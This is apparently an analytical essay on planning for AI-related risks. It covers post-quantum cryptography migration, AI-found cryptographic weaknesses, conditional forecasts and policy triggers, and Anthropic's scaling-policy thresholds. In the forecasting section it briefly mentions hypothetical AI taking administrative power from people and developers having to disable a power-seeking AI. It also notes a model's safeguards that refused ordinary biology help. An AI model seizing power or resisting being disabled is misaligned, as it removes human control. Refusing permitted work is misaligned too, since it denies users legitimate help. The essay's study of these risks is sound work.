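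*A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) cites estimates that migration (*y*) will take at least a decade. It also cites a window of 2027 to 2033 for a quantum computer to break the elliptic curve that Bitcoin uses (*z*). The people who calculated that window based it on companies' roadmaps and don't call it a prediction. A ten-year migration that started now would finish three to nine years after a break in that window, which is too late even for data that doesn't need to stay secret for long.

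*GAUGE* (2026) shows that a migration deadline also implies a forecast. An executive order of June 2026 gave American agencies until 2035 to finish switching to quantum-resistant encryption, but their most important systems must switch sooner, by 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for digital signatures. (*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole transition.) If an agency holds files that must stay secret for ten years and finishes in 2035, the files are safe only if the old encryption remains unbroken until 2045.

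### What the December discoveries changed

By July, AI had found new attacks on cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. They cut the estimated work needed to break one version from 2¹⁵⁰ operations to at most 2¹⁰⁸, a factor of about four trillion. That many operations was still infeasible, and no production system used HAWK, but its designers withdrew it from the American standards process. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to get good at codebreaking, because the switch to new algorithms was already under way.

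The next discoveries affected cryptography that people use. On 2 December three American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed them, and the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed. The companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public, and the new American post-quantum standards don't have them.

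In Mosca's terms, the discoveries reduced *z*, though outsiders can't tell by how much because the companies are withholding their methods. The discoveries didn't change *x*, since a patient's records must stay secret for as long as before, or *y*, since equipment is no easier to replace. If *z* fell from nine years to four, the insurer in the table would go from a year early to four years late.

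The American call for speed is also an attempt to reduce *y*. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own migration from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. This change shows that companies can partly choose *y*, at least if they have plenty of engineers. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), six other technology companies joined the two in supporting the government's guidance. NIST (2026), the American standards institute, told organisations to accelerate and called for a re-evaluation of its projections.

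Britain received the same news through classified channels and kept its timetable, which requires the highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026), Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He argued that organisations could no longer treat the deadlines as optional on the grounds that a codebreaking quantum computer "may never turn up". Financial regulators also kept their deadlines but urged banks and insurers to make contingency plans, according to Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026).

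Keeping the deadline makes sense if British officials think *z* still falls after it, or that rushing would do more harm than waiting. Whitehouse also estimated that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic. People whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything, but older equipment will be harder to upgrade.

### Who receives the warning

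An organisation that can't replace everything at once needs to know which algorithms are weak, but the officials who know won't say. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes people piecing together an answer from hints. The head of Cloudflare, an internet company that had been briefed, advised assuming that both main families of public-key algorithms were affected. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that the problem might be an attack by ordinary computers on widely used elliptic curves.

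Soghoian also cites a Reuters report that the NSA has shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and wants a "first look" at any future findings. Such a rule might keep a weakness from attackers for longer, but it could also give a hospital less warning than a spy agency, even though the hospital probably takes longer to respond. A national figure for warning time would not show that difference.

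The episode also shows that a forecast target can be too narrow. Mosca's inequality needs an outside forecast of *z*, and *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026) points to expert surveys as the source. Those surveys concern quantum computers, but an organisation needs to know when its encryption will fail for any reason, including a mathematical discovery by AI. (Whitehouse wouldn't say whether the new threat involves quantum computers.) The defence is the same in either case, so organisations that had switched for fear of quantum computers were ready for a discovery they hadn't forecast.

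### Changing systems faster

The NSA's advice is mostly about reducing *y*. Otto lists the main steps as finding every place that uses public-key algorithms, deciding what to do about equipment that can't be patched, and moving web services to a newer security protocol. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. This rule doesn't fix old machines, but it stops the problem from growing, since a device bought today may be in service for years.

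Organisations can also build *crypto-agility*, the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the whole system. If this cut the insurer's *y* from five years to one, the insurer would finish just in time even with a *z* of four. Agility would help again if one of the new algorithms failed. NIST remains confident in its post-quantum standards, but a separate discovery by Anthropic's model in November has made Anthropic somewhat less confident that the mathematics behind two of them will hold up in the long run.

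Moving quickly also has drawbacks. Soghoian warns that a rushed migration will cost far more than a planned one and could take important systems down. A hospital that loses access to its patients' records for a week to protect them from a future attacker may do more harm than good.

An organisation can reduce the harm from delay by protecting its systems in a sensible order. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) puts present-day and future decryption risks on one list, measured by the money an organisation loses per unit of time it waits. Suppose a hospital's archive costs it 12 units for every month of delay and takes six months to protect, while its payroll costs 5 a month and takes one month. Protecting payroll first brings the total loss to 1 × 5 + 7 × 12 = 89, compared with 6 × 12 + 7 × 5 = 107 if the archive goes first, because payroll is protected six months sooner and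 the archive only one month later. The rule from scheduling theory is to divide each system's monthly cost by the months of work it needs and begin with the highest result.

Sometimes the slowest step is getting people to agree. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) modelled the switch to quantum-resistant cryptography for Bitcoin and Ethereum, cryptocurrencies whose users have to accept major changes collectively. In the model, a switch begun in 2026 finished around 2029 to 2031, well before a quantum computer arrived in 2035. The switch was at risk only if arguments delayed the start until about 2033 and the quantum computer came early. These results assumed that the threat would be a quantum computer. In its December guidance, the NSA tells operators to remove some methods that cryptocurrencies use, though it doesn't say that anyone has broken them.

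### Finding flaws faster than anyone fixes them

The gap between discovery and repair is easier to count in ordinary software. In November, the security firm VulnCheck counted fixes for only 217 of the about 5,100 flaws in Anthropic's ledger. If those repairs took the seven months since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, repairing the rest at the same rate would take 13 years. The true figure should be much lower, because the ledger may lag behind actual repairs and AI can help write patches. But a backlog grows whenever discovery outpaces repair, and finding more flaws without faster repair makes it grow faster. If AI finds 500 flaws a month and maintainers fix 400, 1,200 more will be waiting after a year.

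OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). If they were right, the most useful purchase may be the time of people who can check a patch, release it and get users to install it. Many of those people don't work for any security agency. Soghoian points out that encryption depends on volunteers and underfunded laboratories.

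### What was missing in the Viral Uplift exercises

Institutions have even less time to improvise when the threat is biological. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) describes ten RAND exercises with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and subject specialists. In the scenario, an accidentally released AI-generated virus causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

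Participants chose better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to add. The exercises also produced proposals for monitoring the spread of such weapons, stronger intelligence and counterintelligence, and playbooks for using these capabilities.

Surveillance adds warning time after a forecast of AI's abilities has stopped being useful. If infections double every five days and surveillance detects an outbreak 20 days sooner, one sixteenth as many people will have caught the virus when the response begins. The laboratories that do this work would also detect a natural outbreak, so the investment is useful even if the forecast about AI is wrong. But the earlier start is worth much less if the country has no stockpile of protective equipment and must wait a year for a vaccine.

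The participants' recommendations depended on judgements such as whether AI merely worsens existing biological threats or changes them completely, and whether it is more effective to restrict AI models or to target the people who might misuse them. A government can fund surveillance without settling either question. But the ranking is weak evidence that surveillance would have worked, because people who have just spent an exercise fighting a pandemic are likely to wish they had known about it sooner, and nobody tested whether they would have used the extra time well.

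### Staff, tests and drills

Planning for readiness moves money towards technical staff in government, bodies that test models, patching and rehearsed plans, all of which can look secondary when planning centres on an AGI date. Cutting response time by a month closes the gap as much as gaining a month of warning, and it can help against several threats at once. A forecast that one capability will arrive in March is of little use in preparing for another, but an official who can evaluate a model for hacking ability this year can evaluate its successor next year.

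Testing bodies help with both periods. When the American and British institutes measured how closely GLM-5.2 followed the leading closed models, they gave defenders an idea of how long they had. Their staff also gained experience that would save time in an emergency. Drills can reveal other delays. For example, a hospital with a good plan for disconnecting its network may discover during a rehearsal that nobody on the night shift has the authority to use it.

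Readiness is hard to score. An observer sees an institution's full response time, *y*, only when something goes wrong. Until then, *y* is often an estimate by managers who want it to be short. Drills give better evidence, but staff usually know they are in one, and the organisers have to guess what an attack would look like.

Once a score affects budgets or careers, people will find ways to raise it without improving readiness. An agency could complete its inventory of old algorithms by the deadline, report full compliance and leave every unpatchable machine in place. It could also pass the same easy drill every year. Surprise tests by outsiders would make this harder, but a hospital can't let outsiders shut down its systems very often.

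An organisation also needs to compare its response time with the time until the threat arrives. Without an estimate of *z* in Mosca's inequality, it can't tell whether a five-year migration would finish in time. General preparations such as hiring good engineers help with many threats, but they eventually compete for money with preparations for specific threats. A hospital group that can afford either new encryption or a separate network for its medical devices, but not both, needs some idea of which attack will come first.

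## Conditional forecasts and policy triggers

A hospital group that can afford only one new defence can ask forecasters for a *conditional forecast*, a forecast of one thing on the assumption that another happens, as well as the date of each attack. For example, it can ask how likely a week-long shutdown is if attackers can download a model with a certain hacking ability, and how likely it is if the group has also moved its medical devices to a separate network by then. The group can also set a *trigger*, an observable condition chosen in advance that starts a planned action or review. It might agree to build the separate network as soon as a government institute finds that an open-weight model can complete a certain kind of attack.

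### Finding the right conditions

Most conditions that could be attached to a forecast would hardly change it. In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried out a way to find conditions that would change it more. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a population below 5,000. They then named plausible events, usually by 2030, 2050 and 2070, that would change this estimate considerably.

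A team of question writers turned the answers into 75 questions with exact rules. One question is based on an idea from an interview, that AI might take administrative power away from people. It resolves as "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of several things, such as freezing the assets of 1 percent of the population for over a year or keeping 5 percent of voting-age citizens out of a national election.

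Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be with and without it. The team scored each question by how much its answer would change a forecaster's extinction estimate on average. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent, but would raise it to 11 percent if an event happened and lower it to 1 percent if it didn't. If the event has a 10 percent chance, the expected change is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.8 percentage points. Another event might raise the estimate to 50 percent, but if its chance is only 1 in 1,000, the expected change is about 0.1 points.

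The team compared 13 interview questions with the ten AI questions that had the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among questions that resolve later, they were eleven times as informative, but that result wasn't statistically significant. The table lists the five best questions of each kind, with the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that each answer would remove.

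| From the interviews | Score | From the platforms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% | Success in aligning superintelligence | 0.28% |
| AI takes administrative power from people | 3.55% | A well-known bet on the Turing test | 0.27% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
| Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI | 1.59% | Machines match human intelligence | 0.14% |
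| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | 1.37% | Restrictions on compute | 0.13% |

All the scores are low, but the one for machines matching human intelligence stands out because much of the debate about AGI concerns a similar question. These forecasters thought they would learn almost nothing about extinction from the answer.

The result is weaker than it looks, because it depends on eight people who were fairly sceptical of the risk and spent no more than a minute on each question. The experts, who put the probability of extinction at 17 percent on average, found questions about advanced capabilities and alignment more informative. McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether the two groups differed because of their views on AI or their skill at forecasting. The scores are also forecasters' predictions of how they would change their own minds, and nobody can start checking them until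 the first questions resolve in 2030.

### Why a high score may not help a planner

These scores measure changes in belief, while the value of information in decision theory counts only changes that lead to a better choice. Learning that AI has caused large-scale deaths would change a forecaster's beliefs a lot, but a government that waited for that answer would have missed its best chance to act. An agency deciding whether to screen orders for synthetic DNA next year would be better off with a less dramatic question, such as whether novices with today's models can complete laboratory work. McCaslin and colleagues treat the search for questions as a first step. Forecasters would then separately estimate how much each policy would reduce the risk and what it would cost.

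Conditional forecasts can also mislead readers who take them as estimates of an event's effect. The study required an event only to be evidence of a change in risk, not to cause it. For example, two worlds might be equally likely, one more dangerous than the other. Restricting compute would halve the risk of catastrophe in both, but governments are more likely to do it in the more dangerous world because they can see some of the danger, so restrictions would be evidence of that world even though they reduce the risk.

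| | Chance of restrictions | Risk with restrictions | Risk without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous world | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| Safer world | 20% | 1% | 2% |

If a forecaster learns that governments have imposed restrictions, the world is probably the dangerous one, and the risk is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 percent. If there are no restrictions, the risk is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 2 = 5.6 percent. Imposing restrictions in both worlds would reduce the average risk from 11 percent to 5.5 percent, but an official who compared the two forecasts, though both are correct, would conclude that restrictions make catastrophe more likely.

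Sarma and colleagues want more conditional forecasts because knowing that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening does little to help an official judge whether a given policy would change that chance. To help with that, forecasters have to estimate what the policy would cause. They could assume that the government chooses a policy at random, or they could forecast the result of each option after learning everything that the government knows. The difference between causation and correlation matters less for conditions that the planner can't influence. For example, a treasury that reads Karger and colleagues' forecasts for rapid AI progress isn't choosing the pace of progress, so it only needs to know what tends to accompany it.

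Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) takes four of the study's most informative events and lets anyone forecast the probability of extinction with and without each one. These paired forecasts are useful for deciding which events to monitor, but they don't show how to respond if one occurs.

### Which policies should wait for what

*Issue Decomposition*, from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, describes a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to write clusters of short-term questions that give early signs of which of several imagined futures is emerging. Planners can then attach a response to each sign. Sarma and colleagues offer a rule for doing this, based on their three stages: capability, deployment and societal transformation.

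| Policy | What it should respond to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | Demonstrated capability | A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous once it exists, even if nobody can buy it |
| Jobs and training | Observed economic effects | Governments can measure job losses, wages and productivity, and adjust the response |
| Research, infrastructure and talent | Nothing: continue whatever the date | These take years to pay off, and stopping and starting is expensive |

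For security, they add that governments should assume the earlier of the plausible dates, because building testing capacity too soon does much less harm than being unprepared. Governments also need access to models before release. An agency has to assess the defences as well as the model, because a new capability doesn't always increase the danger. If a model finds software flaws and defenders get it first, attackers may end up worse off.

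The rule for jobs is riskier, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge, because it assumes that disruption takes years. If AI quickly automated much of office work, retraining might fail for lack of comparable jobs. Benefit systems take years to build, so a labour ministry needs an early trigger to start building them, probably based on AI capability, and a later trigger to start payments, based on employment.

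The rule for research is a good reason to keep funding steady, but not to ignore dates altogether. A government that expects AGI within three years might spend the same amount but put less of it into ten-year programmes.

### Has AI already met RAND's conditions?

In September, AI may have met one of the two conditions that Sarma and colleagues propose for revising long AGI timelines, the one about multiweek software projects. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), one tester used the model to finish, in under a day, a 680,000-line code migration that would have taken an engineering team weeks. That is far more than two weeks of one person's work. But moving code from one system to another is repetitive and easy to check, and this was a single success reported by the company selling the model. The condition doesn't specify a success rate, how much human help is allowed,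 or who decides whether it has been met, and METR's tasks are too short to settle it. A planner should probably count the condition as met anyway, because that only means revising some assumptions, whereas a trigger that shut down an industry would need stronger evidence.

The other condition, that AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research, is harder to judge because "half" could refer to tasks, hours or results. Suppose a laboratory has 900 routine tasks that take an hour each and 100 hard ones that take 20 hours each. An AI that does all the routine tasks has automated 90 percent of the tasks but only 31 percent of the hours, and it may have produced none of the ideas. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures based on still other definitions, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether the industry has passed one half.

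Sarma and colleagues advise against treating such conditions as "trip wires" with automatic consequences, and would instead use indicators to structure a continuing assessment. AI has passed professional exams and exhausted benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. A continuing assessment avoids overreacting to a bad test, but a review with no planned response can easily lead only to another review. At a minimum, planners could decide beforehand who has to meet, how soon, and which options they must accept or reject in writing.

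### Anthropic's two biology thresholds

AI companies already use triggers in their safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare expertise needed for new weapons that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19. A well-funded team could then use the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

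At the lower threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain filters that block dangerous requests, access controls for trusted users, and protection against theft of the model. At the higher threshold, it promises to extend protections at least that strong to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise governments on detecting them early.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Three weeks later it reached the same verdict on Opus 5.5, explaining in that model's *System Card* (2026) that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic nevertheless released Opus 5.5 with expanded biological safeguards, which is sensible when a company isn't sure whether a model has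 crossed a threshold.

Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November, again below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from an exercise in which expert teams used the model on difficult scientific projects. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of 32 participants, 27 thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new an idea was or whether research was relevant.

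Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but wants to know what number would have changed it. The model was nearly twice as helpful as one released less than two months earlier when measured by time saved, but it was nowhere near providing a usable plan when measured by feasibility. Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, producing a step change, and isn't convinced that these tests would catch it in advance. This criticism seems fair because the tests compare each model with the last one, so a series of small steps could cross the threshold without any one of them looking decisive. Someone might also find a better way of using an existing model that takes it over the threshold between tests.

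Anthropic admits in its policy that it can't yet specify which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. A fixed pass mark would have drawbacks, since tests become outdated and a model could reach the mark without being dangerous. But Anthropic could publish a provisional mark before each test and explain any departure from it afterwards. Readers could then tell whether the evidence or the standard had changed.

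### A threshold that people disagree about now

Anthropic also has a threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also crosses it if AI progress becomes twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. Doubling the rate means two years of progress in one, so if models normally improved ninefold a year in effective compute, they would have to improve 81-fold in a year.

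This threshold does contain a number, but people still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed it. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less certain and allowed that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

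Anthropic then warned in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. After reading METR's finding that progress had roughly doubled, she thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz also objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 did not cross it.

Part of the dispute may be about wording. In the system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". Taken literally, that phrase means AI alone must double the pace, whereas the policy requires the total pace to double and AI to be a substantial cause. METR's central estimates, in which AI accounts for only about 80 percent of the acceleration, meet the policy's criterion but fall just short of the system card's stricter one.

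Above the threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report. It also promises much stronger security and full records of its internal AI development. But the strongest responses no longer follow automatically. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that some former commitments are now recommendations for the whole industry, including the demand for a strong argument that catastrophic harm won't become much more likely. Anthropic's reason is that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but that condition is unlikely to hold in a close race.

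### If progress is too sudden

Critics of triggers worry that by the time a test detects a dangerous capability, it will be too late to respond. A planner can allow for this by setting the trigger well below the dangerous level. Suppose an agency is worried about AI that can carry out attacks that would take an expert 64 hours. It tests models every four months and needs eight months to respond, so it may need a year's warning. If the length of attack that AI can carry out doubles every four months, it will double three times in that year, and the agency should set its trigger at 8 hours. If it doubles every two months, the agency should set its trigger at 1 hour.

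AI passed one hour on METR's general tasks long ago, so in the faster case the trigger means starting now. Testing more often and responding faster would both allow a higher trigger. Neither would help if a capability appeared without a weaker version first. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this possibility among the limitations of its assessment of misalignment.

For such cases, a forecast can serve as the trigger. An agency could act once forecasters give the capability a high enough chance of arriving within the time the agency needs to respond, without waiting for a demonstration. Anthropic's research threshold works partly this way, because the company crosses it if it observes or *expects* a doubling. Forecasts can be wrong, though, and early triggers cause false alarms that do some harm. Claude Fable 5 used to switch to a weaker model for many ordinary biology questions. In August,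 Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced changes that reduced these switches by about 85 percent, so that users could get help with tasks such as interpreting laboratory results.

### If companies game the measure

A company that has to slow down or spend money when a measurement reaches 2 has an incentive to find 1.9. It can lower the result through its choice of baseline, benchmarks or survey respondents, without lying. In May, METR (2026) concluded that one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports didn't adequately support its conclusion. A staff survey used in that report provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how the questions were framed.

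Companies can also change the threshold. Anthropic clarified its research threshold in April and revised its threshold for new weapons in May, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). The April change settled an ambiguity, since "doubling progress" could have meant doubling researchers' productivity. Publishing the changes lets outsiders object. Applying the old and new versions side by side to the first few models after a change would be safer still.

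Outside evaluators reduce the problem but don't remove it. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still disclose the redactions and publish its overall conclusions about risk. Regulators could go further by seeing the evidence themselves, keeping some tests secret and changing the tests regularly. An undemanding first response also helps, because a company has little reason to hide a result that leads only to a closer look.

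### If everyone picks a favourite indicator

A single number seems easier to agree on than a page of indicators, from which a company can cite the most reassuring and its critics the most alarming. For example, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that in METR's work on Anthropic the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included.

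But those are all estimates of one quantity. People who agree on a single number can still use it selectively if they can choose how to calculate it, and an AGI date gives them even more room to do so because they can also choose how to define AGI.

The remedy is to decide in advance how to combine the indicators. Suppose there are five, and each has a 70 percent chance of detecting a real danger and a 10 percent chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the rules compare as follows:

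| Rule for starting a review | Chance of catching a real danger | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen indicator | 70% | 10% |
| Any one of the five | 99.8% | 41% |
| At least two of the five | 97% | 8% |

Requiring two of the five indicators is better in both respects than relying on one. Real indicators share benchmarks and mistakes, so the advantage would be smaller. The best set would combine different kinds of evidence, such as private tests, records of how a company uses AI, and incident reports.

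A single number still has an advantage when rivals need a limit that each can check, as in OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity. Two companies that don't trust each other might choose a crude measure that both can verify over a better one that takes 11 weeks and a team of outside investigators. A government deciding when to review its own plans doesn't need a rival's agreement, so it can use the better evidence.
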